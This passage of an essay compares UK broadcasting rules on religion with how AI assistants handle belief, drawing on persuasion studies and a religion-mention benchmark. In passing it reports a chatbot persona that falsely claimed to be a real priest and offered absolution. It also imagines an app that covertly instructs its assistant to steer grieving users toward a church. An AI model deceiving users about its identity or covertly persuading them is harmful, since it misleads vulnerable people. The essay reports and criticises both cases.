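The case for keeping quiet starts from the same concern as Rule 5.9, the influence of a voice people hear regularly. Sebastian Krügel and colleagues tested this on a moral question in 2023. They repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got arguments both for and against. Each of 767 Americans then read one of these answers and judged a similar dilemma. Their judgments moved towards the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, but 80% said they would have judged the same way without it.

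The model is long out of date, but the finding is mainly about readers. It may not carry over fully to abortion, because many people have lifelong convictions about abortion but not about runaway trams. Even a small effect would add up if one assistant gave the same verdict to everyone who asked, because it would push millions of people in the same direction, each in private. A columnist has less influence because she is one of many, and other columnists answer her.

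The experiment gives a second reason for assistants to withhold their opinions. ChatGPT changed sides on a moral question from one request to the next, and neither group of readers could have known. A bishop or philosopher who changed sides would have to explain why. Newer models may be more consistent, but an update can still change an assistant's opinion overnight without anyone having reconsidered the question.

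### Two objections

The first objection is that declining to state a view doesn't remove it. An assistant that won't say whether abortion is wrong still has to decide how warmly to write a fundraising letter for an abortion clinic or a pro-life charity, and whether to mention adoption to a pregnant seventeen-year-old. If training has given it a lean, that lean can affect these decisions, and users could at least allow for it if they had heard the assistant's opinion. Audiences have some protection against a partisan presenter's bias because they know the presenter's views.

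This is a good objection to an assistant that says it has no leanings, since that may well be false, but it is a weaker argument for giving verdicts. Nobody can be sure that a model's account of its own views matches how it behaves, so disclosing those views might mislead users. Disclosure would also persuade users while warning them. Rule 5.8 requires a presenter to declare her place on the hospice board, not her opinion on assisted dying. The equivalent for an AI maker would be to measure how its assistant treats the two letters and publish the result, which informs users without telling them what to think.

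The second objection is that some moral questions deserve an answer. Lawrence Stenhouse's Humanities Curriculum Project, which began in Britain in 1967, asked teachers to chair classroom discussions of controversial subjects without giving their own opinions. The philosopher Mary Warnock replied in 1975 that a teacher who never says where she thinks the evidence points has failed to show her pupils how to get from evidence to a conclusion. A commenter on *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, an essay about the first version of OpenAI's rules, made the related complaint that institutions present both sides when they don't want to look biased, and said it would be better to make the AI acutely aware of the difference between facts and values.

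An assistant can do some of what Warnock wanted without giving a verdict, by testing arguments and leaving the conclusion to the user. If a user argues that abortion is wrong because it causes breast cancer, the assistant can say that this is untrue, since a 2004 analysis of 53 studies found no such effect. It can point out that someone who opposes abortion because all human life is sacred needs to say what that implies about the death penalty. It can tell a supporter of abortion rights that "my body, my choice" doesn't answer someone who thinks two bodies are involved.

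An assistant also does not have to withhold its opinion on every question. It can say slavery was wrong without taking sides in a live dispute. But somebody has to decide which questions are live, and I think this is the part of the objection that has no complete reply.

If an assistant condemns slavery but gives no opinion on abortion, a person who believes that abortion kills a child will conclude that it treats abortion as the lesser wrong. The assistant's maker can reply that informed people still disagree about abortion, but informed people also disagreed about slavery in 1800.

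The objection is strongest when the question is personal. A woman who asks "Was it wrong?" about an abortion she had last year doesn't want a survey of the debate, and a refusal could easily sound like a judgment. A machine's verdict, whichever way it went, wouldn't comfort her much either. If she has said that she is Catholic, the assistant can tell her that her Church regards abortion as a grave sin but also teaches that it can be forgiven, and that a 2016 ruling by Pope Francis lets any priest absolve it. If she hasn't mentioned a religion, the assistant can ask what is troubling her before it describes any teaching.

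## Special rules for religious programmes

A priest on a Christian channel may call abortion a grave sin without anyone giving an opposing view, but Section Four of the Code limits how he may speak about other people's beliefs and what he may ask of his viewers. The section applies to every programme in which religion is the central subject or a significant part. According to Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section 4* (2009), these include current affairs and history programmes about religion as well as acts of worship, but not plainly non-religious comedy or drama.

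The table summarises the seven rules in Ofcom's *Section four* (2021) and shows which ones Ofcom proposed in July 2026 to keep for the BBC's online material.

| Rule | What it requires of religious programmes | July 2026 proposal for BBC online |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | A "proper degree of responsibility" for the content | Keep |
| 4.2 | No abusive treatment of the beliefs of a religion's followers | Keep |
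| 4.3 | The audience must know which religion or denomination it is dealing with | Drop |
| 4.4 | No promotion of religious beliefs by stealth | Drop |
| 4.5 | No seeking recruits on general television (radio and specialist religious channels may) | Drop |
| 4.6 | No improper exploitation of the audience's susceptibilities | Keep |
| 4.7 | Due objectivity about claims that a living person has special powers, and no such claims when many children may be watching | Drop |

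A general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is roughly like a general television channel, since people of every belief use it for many purposes. A church or an app company can also set up a faith assistant, which speaks for one religion and is closer to a specialist religious channel. Many faith assistants run on the same models as general ones, so the two may differ only by a page of instructions.

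### Criticism, abuse and accuracy

Ofcom explained in its July 2026 consultation that Rule 4.2 lets followers of one religion criticise another, or its founder, as long as they stop short of "pejorative abuse". Ofcom would look for statements that revile or attack religious views and the people who hold them, without enough justification from the context. A Muslim scholar can say that the Trinity contradicts the oneness of God, but calling Christians filthy for believing in it would probably break the rule.

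A faith assistant could therefore tell a user that Hindus are mistaken about rebirth, but it couldn't sneer at them. A general assistant could set out the case against Scientology under the same restriction. Lack of intent wouldn't excuse an insult from either. When commercial radio companies asked Ofcom to penalise only deliberate abuse, Ofcom refused because the Act makes no such distinction. This approach suits assistants because it doesn't require anyone to determine whether a language model meant to be rude.

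The rule does not protect atheism or agnosticism from abuse. The National Secular Society asked Ofcom to include them, but Ofcom replied that Parliament had mentioned only "religious views and beliefs". Complaints about the treatment of humanists fall under the general rules on harm and offence instead. No Act of Parliament binds AI developers on this point, so they have little reason to protect a Methodist's convictions from abuse but not a humanist's.

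A second gap matters more for assistants. Ofcom's first draft required broadcasters to describe religious beliefs with "due accuracy and fairness", but Ofcom deleted this requirement, reasoning that the duty of responsibility in Rule 4.1 already covered it. The Church of England and the Chief Rabbi's Office had welcomed the requirement, while ITV thought it might be impossible to meet and the BBC said it had no legal basis. Ofcom also rejected the Muslim Council of Britain's proposal that broadcasters take advice from a group representing the religion in question, because the proposal concerned programme production rather than content.

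The deletion may do little harm on television, where much religious programming shows believers describing their own faith. But people constantly ask AI assistants to describe someone else's faith. A developer that adopted Section Four for its assistant would want to restore the deleted rule, and probably to add the Muslim Council's advice.

### Knowing who is speaking

Ofcom reports from its research for these rules that audiences "of all faiths and none" will accept an insider's explanation of a religion they don't share, as long as it is clear who is speaking and for what purpose. The research was qualitative, so it can't show how many people feel this way. Still, it suggests that much of the hedging in assistants' answers is unnecessary. Once an assistant has said that it is explaining Orthodox Judaism, it doesn't need to write "Orthodox Jews believe" in every sentence.

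For a general assistant, following Rule 4.3 mostly means naming the tradition behind an answer. This is easy when someone asks about the Sabbath, but harder when someone asks how to get over a divorce and the assistant tells her to let go of attachment, or that everything happens for a reason. The first sounds Buddhist and the second assumes some kind of providence, but if the assistant doesn't say so, she may take either as common sense.

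A faith assistant has to make its denomination clear, even if its makers might prefer to be less specific. An app called "Bible Chat", for example, could be Catholic, Baptist or Adventist, and each would answer a question about the Sabbath or the saints differently. Ofcom let broadcasters choose how to make a programme's religion clear, and rejected a British Humanist Association proposal for a compulsory announcement at the start of each programme. An app whose name doesn't indicate its denomination could state it in its first message.

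The drafters of the identity rule could hardly have foreseen AI-generated religious figures. *They look like religious teachers. But they're AI* (Anis, 2026) reports on such figures with audiences in the millions. Dazed's *Can AI gurus answer our most burning spiritual questions?* (2026) describes fake monks and a glamorous digital Jesus as existing to profit from people's search for meaning. ABC News' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026) covers real gurus who offer chatbots.

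An AI-generated monk in saffron robes arguably satisfies Rule 4.3, because anyone can tell that he is supposed to be a Buddhist. But his appearance doesn't reveal that he has never taken vows, or that no monastery could discipline him for bad teaching. Ofcom could assume that a preacher was a person, but an AI persona should also make clear that it is a machine and who runs it. A living guru's chatbot does better on the second point, because his followers know who is responsible for it.

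An AI that makes its religion clear can still mislead users about its religious office. In April 2024 the American group Catholic Answers launched Father Justin, an animated priest who answered questions about Catholicism. Although it was clear which church the character spoke for, it told users that it was a real priest and offered absolution, which under Catholic teaching only an ordained man can give. Within days the group changed the character to a layman called Justin. Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk whom Anis quotes, objects more broadly that AI may help with information and insight but "can't actually transmit spirituality".

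### Promotion by stealth

Rule 4.4 concerns programmes with a hidden religious purpose. Ofcom said the rule should not worry genuine religious organisations that are open about what they are doing. A television series on coping with stress might breach it if a religious movement had secretly designed the series to spread its doctrine.

A company can easily use an assistant to promote beliefs by stealth. It could run a bereavement app and instruct the assistant, out of the user's sight, to steer conversations towards its founder's church. A general assistant could also lean towards a religion, or away from all of them, because of its training. Rule 4.4 wouldn't cover an unintended lean, since it forbids programmes to "seek to promote" beliefs, but the effect on the user would be the same.

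The best evidence of how much a hidden lean could sway people comes from experiments in which researchers told a model to change people's minds. In the largest, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain each talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations moved opinion by about 9 points on average on a 100-point scale, and by about 16 points in the setup most heavily optimised for persuasion. Special training and instructions made far more difference than tailoring arguments to the individual. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

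In *Nature* the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether AI models could change voters' support for candidates. Before the 2024 American election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved about 10 points. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than in a debate between two people. Without those details, GPT-4 had no clear advantage.

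Personal details look important in Salvi's result but minor in Hackenburg's. I would put more weight on Hackenburg's because its sample was far larger, though the two studies also compared different things.

Nearly all of this research is about politics, and a few minutes of argument may have much less effect on a faith that someone shares with her family and practises every week. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their choice by about 20%, and that the effect lasted at least two months. So strongly held beliefs can change, but a conspiracy theory makes claims about evidence in a way that much religious belief does not.

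In 2023 Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues found that people considered robot preachers less credible than human ones. American Christians also rated a sermon as less credible when they thought an AI had written it. If that holds for today's assistants, a fake monk gains credibility by hiding that he is an AI, which is a good practical reason to enforce the identity rule. The rule isn't a complete safeguard, though, since people in the political experiments changed their minds even when they knew they were talking to a machine.

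The experiments also tested deliberate persuasion. An assistant that explains Lent to someone who asked is not trying to convert them, so its effect is presumably smaller. The experiments are better evidence about the bereavement app, where the company has given the assistant a goal without the user's knowledge.

### Benefits, recruits and people who want to leave

Ofcom counts it as recruitment to tell people that they "should, ought or need to join a faith", but not to proclaim the benefits of a belief. A woman on a general channel can say that prayer got her through chemotherapy, even if she obviously hopes viewers will try it, but she can't tell them to join her church. *Songs of Praise*, the BBC's long-running hymn programme, is allowed because it expresses Christian belief without appealing directly to viewers to join.

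When Ofcom consulted on the rule about religious recruitment, the BBC thought recruitment was acceptable, because people face commercial pressure all the time and can make up their own minds. ITV, Channel 4 and Five opposed it. People in the focus groups strongly objected to recruitment, which they found patronising and associated with religious extremes, and they feared that television would give airtime to charismatic but untrustworthy presenters. Ofcom kept the existing ban on general television because its viewers were more likely to come across recruitment "unawares". Radio stayed exempt, and the Church of England had pointed out that recruitment there had caused no known trouble.

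So the ban protects people from an appeal they didn't choose to hear, and doesn't treat conversion itself as a harm. That makes it fairly easy to apply to a man who types, "I want to become a Muslim. What do I do?", because he has raised the subject himself. A general assistant can explain the declaration of faith, tell him what to expect at a mosque and help him find one. It would be doing what Ofcom bans if it told him that he ought to convert, or if it remembered the conversation and asked a week later why he hadn't done it yet, which a television preacher can't do with an individual viewer.

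Suppose a woman writes that she has stopped believing and wants to leave the Jehovah's Witnesses. Rule 4.5 doesn't cover her case, because Ofcom defines seeking recruits as appealing to people to join a religion. A programme that urged viewers to give up religion altogether would not count as recruiting. An assistant's maker should treat requests for help joining and leaving a religion alike. The woman should get practical help too, including a warning that members who leave formally may lose contact with relatives who stay. In some countries, leaving a religion can also bring criminal charges or violence, and she would need to know that before she told anyone.

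An assistant can easily favour one side through small differences in its replies, even if it never states an opinion. If it asks the man joining a religion whether he has thought about his family's reaction, but congratulates the woman leaving one on thinking for herself, it has favoured leaving. Researchers have begun to test assistants on questions about conversion.

A faith assistant has the same freedom to recruit as a specialist religious channel, because its users chose it. It shouldn't have that freedom if the same company puts it inside a homework app. If a user asks a Catholic assistant in its own app about leaving the Church, it can say that it hopes he will stay, but even there it shouldn't pretend that leaving is impossible or keep changing the subject. United Christian Broadcasting, which wanted more freedom to recruit, told Ofcom that all invitations to believe should be free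 of "threats, coercion or deception", and that would be a reasonable standard for invitations to stop believing as well.

### Exploiting people at a bad moment

Rule 4.6 forbids only *improper* exploitation, so some exploitation is allowed. Ofcom's example of the proper kind is a religious station inviting people to get in touch if they want to understand more. Its example of the improper kind is abusing or denigrating someone's belief to make them change it, on the grounds that something bad might happen if they don't. Telling a viewer "Your gods are demons, and your son won't recover until you give them up" would fit that description.

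Many religions teach that unbelief has terrible consequences, and a faith assistant can explain its church's doctrine of hell to someone who asks. But using that doctrine to frighten a grieving user into baptism is close to Ofcom's example, even if the assistant never insults her present beliefs.

The more familiar problem is exploiting religious audiences for money. In 2011, presenters on the Islamic channel Noor TV offered prayers and a gift of earth from the Prophet Muhammad's tomb to viewers who donated. Ofcom found that the programme had improperly exploited its audience and fined the channel £75,000. A subscription app could exploit its users similarly by pausing a prayer for a sick child halfway through until the parent pays.

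Ofcom has dealt with some of the most serious cases on religious channels under its general harm rule, Rule 2.1. The main example is Loveworld, an evangelical Christian channel, which in 2020 broadcast claims that 5G had caused the pandemic and that hydroxychloroquine was a cure for Covid-19. Ofcom had already made the channel broadcast summaries of its findings, and its *Decision on further sanction* (2020) imposed no further penalty. That December, Loveworld showed *The Global Day of Prayer*, a 29-hour programme. Ofcom's *Decision* (2021) records that some speakers said the "deep state" had planned the pandemic and that the vaccine was a way of putting "nanochips" into people. Ofcom fined the channel £125,000, and its *Notice of Sanction* calls the breaches serious, repeated and reckless.

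In May 2024 Loveworld broadcast *Echoes of Truth*, which included a documentary claiming that vaccines against polio and HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer, were part of a plan to reduce the world's population. A sermon clip warned new parents that Satan was pushing to have their babies vaccinated. In 2026 Ofcom fined the channel £200,000 for its fifth breach of the harm rule since June 2020. Ofcom stated that it had not found a breach of Rule 4.6.

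Ofcom's reasons are still relevant to faith assistants. The channel relied on its right to religious freedom, and Ofcom agreed that it could teach its faith but found that these claims went beyond religious teaching. Ofcom also thought the pastor's authority made matters worse. The presenters called him "our man of God", and Ofcom's research had found that audiences for religious programmes are more inclined to believe the speaker. The documentary told viewers to listen to everything and then choose, but that one remark could not protect them from the rest of the programme.

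A developer that has its assistant speak as a priest should therefore hold its health advice to a higher standard. Adding "please consult your doctor" at the end would not make a page of dangerous advice acceptable.

How the rule applies to general assistants depends on who is vulnerable, and Ofcom's research found that almost anyone can be after a major life event. *The Guru in Your Pocket* (Shipley, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which about one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice. A television preacher can't tell which of his viewers are recently bereaved, but users often tell an assistant about their loss. The persuasion experiments didn't set out to recruit people in crisis, so they can't show how much more easily an assistant could influence someone in that position. Until there is evidence on this, a general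 assistant shouldn't introduce a religion as the answer to a loss unless the user has brought religion up.

### Healers, prophets and machines

Rule 4.7 is aimed mainly at people who claim to heal or prophesy. The Church of England noticed that the draft might apply to the resurrection of Christ, and a worried individual asked Ofcom to regard Jesus as a living person. Ofcom's guidance now exempts the founders of recognised religions, such as Jesus and the Buddha. It doesn't define "recognised", which leaves a new movement with a living founder in a weaker position than an old one whose miracles nobody can investigate.

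If a woman with diabetes asks a general assistant whether a particular pastor can cure her, due objectivity means saying that followers report cures, that there is no good evidence for them, and that she must keep taking her insulin. A faith assistant can add that its church believes God heals, but it still can't vouch for the pastor.

Broadcasters protect children from such claims through scheduling, but an assistant can't schedule its answers. It would need a reasonable idea of the user's age, or have to answer everyone as if a child might be reading. Answering everyone that way has little downside here, because an adult asking about a healer deserves a careful answer too.

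The rule covers claims about living people or groups, so it doesn't cover a chatbot's claims to forgive sins, speak with the dead or pass on messages from God. Makers could fill this gap by prohibiting their chatbots from making such claims at all, because no major religion teaches that a language model has these powers.

### The shorter list for BBC online material

In its July 2026 draft, Ofcom kept only the three rules that Parliament had already put, in substance, into the Communications Act. They would apply to any "religious online item", such as an article or video in which religion is central or significant. Ofcom expected the BBC to publish very few such items.

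Ofcom gave two main reasons for dropping the other four rules. The first was that the concerns behind them came from specialist programmes, such as those aimed at followers of one religion, and so mattered less for the BBC, with its public mission and broad audience. The second was that the three general rules or the section protecting under-eighteens would cover any remaining harm. Ofcom is not abandoning religion rules altogether, and its draft code for the most-watched streaming services also includes some.

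This reasoning is sound for the BBC, which doesn't speak for a faith and has editors who can work out what "proper responsibility" requires. It doesn't transfer well to assistants, because anyone with access to a general model can turn it into a specialist religious service with a few lines of instructions, and users may not know those instructions exist. Ofcom could safely drop the rules on identity and stealth for the BBC's website, but those rules would protect the users of such a service.

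## How minority faiths and non-believers gained airtime

Section Four of the Code limits what believers may do on air, but it doesn't entitle any religion to airtime. Someone has to divide the hours, and a station that gives its only religious slot to the Methodists excludes everyone else, even if unintentionally. Broadcasters and governments have tried at least four ways of sharing access. An AI maker that wants religious groups to have a say in its assistant's rules would probably arrive at one of the same methods.

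### Four ways to share access

In 1923, within a year of its first broadcasts, the BBC set up a committee of clergymen, later called the Central Religious Advisory Committee, to advise on services and talks. The BBC had a monopoly, so the churches could not broadcast elsewhere, and the committee let the main ones settle their differences in private, which suited its members. But the BBC also used the idea of a Christian "mainstream" to decide who could broadcast. This kept out groups such as Christian Scientists and spiritualists, and the churches on the committee had little reason to vote themselves less airtime. The committee did not accept until the 1970s that religious programmes should also reflect Britain's other faiths.

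Humanists waited even longer. Humanists UK, a campaign group for non-religious people, eventually got a place on the Standing Conference on Religion and Belief, an independent body that liaised with the BBC. But a broadcaster can stop consulting a body that only advises it, and the conference has not met since 2013.

German law gives religious bodies seats on the councils that supervise public broadcasters, alongside unions, employers and politicians. Council members elect the broadcaster's director-general and monitor its standards, but they don't make programmes. At ZDF, a national television broadcaster, the Protestant and Catholic churches have two seats each and the Central Council of Jews has one. In 2014 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that ZDF's council had too many members close to the state and told lawmakers to include a wider range of groups. The revised ZDF treaty added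 a seat for Muslims.

A seat guaranteed by law is more secure than an invitation, but an organisation has to fill it. The churches have bishops and membership rolls, while German Muslims have several competing associations, and many Muslims belong to none of them. People without a religion make up more than four in ten Germans but have no seat of their own on the ZDF council. Few of them join organisations for non-believers, so lawmakers have no obvious body to choose.

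The Netherlands gave churches and other belief groups airtime and public money without requiring them to recruit members, as ordinary public broadcasters had to. Jews, Hindus, Buddhists and humanists all had their own broadcasters, which gave them control over how they were described on television. The weakness was that the regulator generally licensed only one body for each tradition. Rival Muslim organisations competed for that licence for years, and by choosing one the regulator was in effect deciding who represented Dutch Islam. The arrangement also depended on government funding, which ended in 2016, and larger broadcasters took over some of the programmes.

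Canada made religious channels themselves responsible for airing differing views. Its regulator had been unwilling to license stations that spoke for a single faith, so Vision TV, which launched in 1988, sold time to many faiths on one channel and also ran general programmes that it chose itself. In 1993 the regulator began to allow single-faith channels, provided they gave differing views, including views about religion, a reasonable opportunity to be heard. This is stricter than the British rule, under which a religious channel doesn't have to air a reply as long as it keeps to doctrine. But the owner of a Canadian channel still chooses which outsiders appear and when, and where a channel sells its time, a faith's share depends on how much money it has.

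### Robert Scott and the American regulator

Of the four arrangements, only the Dutch one gave non-believers their own programmes. Under the other three, they had to argue that non-belief counted as a position on religion.

In March 1945 Robert Harold Scott, a retired court reporter from Palo Alto, California, asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to revoke the licences of three radio stations. The stations broadcast church services, prayers and direct arguments against atheism, but had refused to give or sell him time to argue for atheism. *Documents of American Broadcasting* (Kahn, 1973) reprints the decision and the stations' reasons for refusing. KFRC said it firmly believed that spreading atheism was not in the public interest. NBC, which owned KPO, said it found it "difficult to imagine" that God's existence was controversial merely because relatively few people disbelieved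 in it. KQW said the question was not important enough to displace an existing programme.

On 19 July 1946 the FCC denied Scott's petition because the problem went far beyond three stations, but it rejected most of the stations' arguments. It reasoned that freedom to believe includes freedom to disbelieve, and that keeping someone off the radio can silence him as effectively as punishing him. It also asked how a station would identify an atheist. Believers' ideas of God vary so much that "the God of one man does not exist for another", and Romans had called the early Christians atheists for rejecting the pagan gods. A station that bars atheists therefore has to decide which ideas of God count as belief, and it could use that power against any believer it disliked.

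None of this gave atheists a right to airtime. The FCC accepted that a station might not have room for every religious group, let alone for everyone who opposed religion, and that not every idea is a public controversy. Stations only had to avoid blanket exclusion, and they couldn't deny people a chance to answer attacks on their beliefs just because few people held them. Time magazine told its readers that disbelievers were now entitled to all the radio time they could get, which was literally true but didn't guarantee them much.

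KQW did broadcast a talk by Scott. Vena (1997), in *Scott's 1946 Broadcast An "Atheist Milestone"*, dates it to 17 November 1946 and calls it the first out-and-out atheist broadcast. It aired in the Mormon Tabernacle Choir's usual slot, and Protestants, Catholics, Jews and Mormons protested. By October 1948 a House of Representatives committee was investigating the FCC's decision, according to the newsletter of the educational broadcasters' association, NAEB (1948).

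The FCC's *In Re Application of Robert H. Scott, Saratoga, Calif* (1970) made the limits of the decision clearer. This Scott, possibly the same man, complained about *Romper Room*, a programme whose children regularly recited a grace beginning "God is great. God is good." He argued that this amounted to telling viewers that atheism was mistaken. The FCC replied, as it had already ruled in 1963, that stations could reasonably conclude that prayers and church services were not one side of a controversy.

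Commissioner Nicholas Johnson dissented. He thought God's existence had been controversial since the founders wrote the First Amendment, and that a regulator which allowed the prayer but barred any reply was favouring religion. He also admitted that the station might have passed if the FCC had looked at its whole output, since plenty of television promoted values at odds with every major faith. Under the majority's ruling, an atheist could ask to reply only if a station argued about religion, and most religious programmes take religion for granted.

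### Margaret Knight's talks

The best-known early case in Britain is Margaret Knight, a psychology lecturer at Aberdeen University. In January 1955 she gave two half-hour talks on the BBC Home Service arguing that children should learn morality without religion. An account of the reaction on the Oxford University Press blog (2012) calls her the nation's number one "folk devil" of that year.

Knight had spent years trying to get on air. According to Humanists UK, influential people inside the BBC repeatedly and secretly blocked her because they feared an attack on Christian values. The BBC broadcast her talks and apologised to her only after she appealed to Barbara Wootton, a BBC governor and fellow humanist. The churches could press their case through a standing committee, but Knight needed a sympathetic governor, and someone with the same views and no such ally would presumably have stayed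 off the air.

According to the World Socialist Movement's *Atheism On The Air*, some critics objected that a monopoly had let her attack religion without letting the other side speak. The complaint was odd, because the broadcaster had been airing Christian services for three decades. A believer also got to answer her on 19 January, when she debated Jenny Morton, whose husband was deputy leader of the Iona Community, a Scottish Christian group. They agreed on little except that love was the most important thing in bringing up children, according to a news report from the time, *Vigorous B.B.C. Debate On Morals And Religion*.

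Accounts differ on whether the BBC had always planned this debate. Time reported in 1955 that the BBC had scheduled Knight for three talks, while the World Socialist Movement says she had arranged only two and the BBC added the discussion after the outcry. If the second account is right, the believers got within a week the kind of reply that Scott had spent more than a year asking for.

The outcry may also have been smaller than its reputation suggests. In a letter printed in The Spectator's *Morals Without Religion* (1956), Knight counted only three hostile national papers and noted that one of them, the *Daily Telegraph*, later published articles supporting the broadcasts. She was not a neutral witness, but anyone could have checked her list. Three papers may still have been enough to affect other speakers. On 29 January 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote to the BBC that he understood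 it did not wish to "burn their fingers again", according to the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 67337*. He was inferring the BBC's motives, though he knew the people there well enough to guess.

### "Thought for the Day"

"Thought for the Day" is a three-minute religious talk in the middle of Radio 4's *Today* programme, and non-religious speakers can't give it. The BBC has come close to changing this at least once. Christian Today's *Christians want Thought for the Day to stay religious* quotes Mark Damazer, then Radio 4's controller, as saying there was possibly "quite a strong argument" for including humanists.

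In 2018, patrons of Humanists UK wrote to the BBC's director-general to ask for a place on Thought for the Day. They argued that excluding humanists implied that humanists had less to contribute on ethics than religious people. The BBC refused that November, according to Evangelicals Now's *BBC says ‘no’* (2019). The Christian Institute's *BBC rebuffs humanists’ grab for Thought for the Day* reports the BBC's reason, that the slot features the world's "major faith traditions" and serves a distinct purpose within the BBC's output as a whole. Under that wording, a Pagan or a member of a new religious movement would also have trouble getting a place.

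The two sides mostly disagree about whether to judge balance within the slot or across the whole programme. The humanists look at the slot, where they get no airtime. Nick Baines, then Bishop of Leeds and a regular speaker, looked at the programme around it, which he thought rested on "secular humanist assumptions" that three minutes of religion helped offset. Lois Lee, an academic who studies non-religion, partly agrees with him. In the University of Kent's *Thought for the Day will simply not survive*, she observes that non-religious perspectives already run through BBC programmes, though she also thinks the slot can't last if it stays exclusively religious.

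A news programme doesn't make the case for humanism by leaving out God, though Baines has a point. Someone who listened to *Today* every morning for ten years would hear several hundred Christians talk about death or duty, but might never learn how a humanist thinks about either. John Humphrys, who presented *Today* for decades, called the exclusion of humanists discriminatory after he left, as Humanists UK's *John Humphrys calls out Thought for the Day* (2019) reported.

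The Radio 4 slot is still closed to humanists, according to Humanists UK, which last raised the subject with BBC and Ofcom officials in 2025. Some regional versions now admit them, including Northern Ireland's since 2021. The group also lost some legal support. The Communications Act 2003 had described public service broadcasting as including programmes on "religion and other beliefs", but the Media Act 2024 replaced this with a reference to the lives and concerns of different communities and traditions.

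Meanwhile, public service broadcasters have less religion and ethics airtime to share among faiths and non-believers. It fell by 42% between 2010 and 2022, according to Ofcom figures quoted in the Church Times. In October 2026 the BBC was planning further cuts to its religion department, including to *The Daily Service*, according to The Catholic Network's *Britain needs more understanding of religion, not less* (2026).

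### How often assistants mention religion

An assistant can give a Zoroastrian who asks about the afterlife two thousand words without shortening its answer to a Catholic. The FCC's main reason for letting stations turn people away, limited airtime, therefore doesn't apply once somebody asks. Space is still limited in answers to people who didn't mention religion, because they all have to read any extra sentence about prayer.

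In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) tested AI assistants with a benchmark called AllFaith. It has 150 questions that don't mention religion but on which a religion might have something to offer, such as "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?" and "What happens after we die?" The researchers work at Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva, four American universities with religious roots.

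Most of the questions came from real conversations. The researchers extracted about 1.2 million possible questions from about 838,000 public ChatGPT conversations. One language model cut these to about 4,500, another cut them to 1,100, and people then chose 205. The team added 138 questions from religious sources and surveyed the public about all 343.

Each of 1,125 Americans rated ten questions from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes") on whether they would expect an answer to mention religious ideas, practices or leaders. The average was around 3, or "maybe". People who were more religious gave higher scores, but non-religious people also gave moderate ones.

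The researchers then asked 27 models each of the final 150 questions once, with no standing instructions. Eight models came from OpenAI, four from Anthropic, two each from Google, xAI, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and one from Baidu. They included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all since overtaken. Gemini 3.1 Pro also acted as judge, scoring each answer from 0 (no religion) to 4 (mostly religious). The researchers reduced these scores to yes or no, so a passing mention of a rabbi counted as much as a page on repentance.

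The models mentioned religion in about 8% of answers on average. Most were close to that figure, but Grok 4.20 mentioned religion noticeably more often.

The 8% comes from the 150 questions that Wingate and colleagues kept because they had the largest gaps between people's expectations and models' answers. That selection guaranteed a large gap, and the rate for everyday questions could be higher or lower. The full set of 343 questions gives a fairer result. People's ratings and the models' behaviour were only weakly correlated across that set (0.26, where 1 would be a perfect match), so models don't seem to bring in religion where people most expect it.

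Even that comparison is loose, because the survey asked about a conversation "between two ordinary people", not one with an AI, and people can expect something without wanting it. The judge may also have been stricter than the rules required. One published example was scored as having no religion, even though it advises the user to consider talking to a "spiritual advisor".

The finding OSV News reported, that models bring up religion more for abstract questions than for practical troubles, also looks less reliable in the full paper. The abstract and discussion report that pattern, and the discussion lists grief among the lowest-scoring subjects. But the results section lists grief among the higher-scoring themes and puts meaning and purpose among the lower ones. The two passages seem to use different sets of categories, which may explain the conflict. Until the researchers resolve it, the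 low overall rate is safer to rely on than the pattern.

Access to the benchmark has also been uneven. Of the 41 final questions that didn't come from ChatGPT users, 26 came from Latter-day Saint materials, seven from Protestant sources, five from Jewish ones and three from Catholic ones. None came from Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist or Sikh contributors, although the benchmark's name implies wider coverage. The sources reflect which universities joined the project, much as the BBC's early services reflected which churches sat on its committee. Wingate and colleagues say they want a broader selection of faiths in later versions.

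### When nobody asked about religion

The obvious objection is that the models may be right to leave religion out. A man who asks how to get over his depression wants help with depression. If he is an atheist, advice to pray is presumptuous, and if he has escaped an abusive church, it could be much worse. It is also unclear which religion the assistant should suggest. A believer can fix the omission by typing "I'm a Muslim", which no radio listener could do. Ofcom keeps religious recruitment off general television because people come across it unawares, and that reason also supports the omission.

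Wingate and colleagues accept much of this. They don't want religion in every answer, and they recognise that developers may fear seeming to proselytise. But they argue that "secularism is not necessarily neutrality", and that an assistant that always recommends therapists and never clergy gradually removes religion from the ways people think about their problems. They suggest that it could mention religious support as one option, or ask whether the person would like advice from a religious perspective.

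Critics who object that AI assistants assume there is no God are making the reverse of Scott's complaint about *Romper Room*, which was that the programme assumed that God exists. Anyone who found Scott persuasive ought to take these critics seriously.

The researchers' case is strongest when an answer already lists people to turn to. In their early informal tests, models often suggested a friend, a teacher or a coach but rarely a pastor, priest or imam. Adding "or someone from your religious community, if you have one" takes a non-believer about a second to read and puts no one under pressure to join a religion.

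The argument is much weaker for another of Wingate and colleagues' examples, "How old is the universe?" The model answered 13.8 billion years, and they fault it for leaving out creation narratives and young-earth views. As with the age of the earth, offering a young-earth figure as another perspective would be false balance, even if many of the people surveyed expected religion to come up.

A developer could train its assistant to score well on this benchmark by having it add that one clause to every answer, which would irritate people and help almost nobody. The score also doesn't measure whether mentions are shared fairly among religions, because an assistant that only ever suggested a pastor would get full marks. Since the scoring covers religious ideas, practices and leaders, suggesting a humanist celebrant would probably earn no credit. It would be worth building a matching test of how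 often assistants suggest a humanist funeral to a non-religious person.

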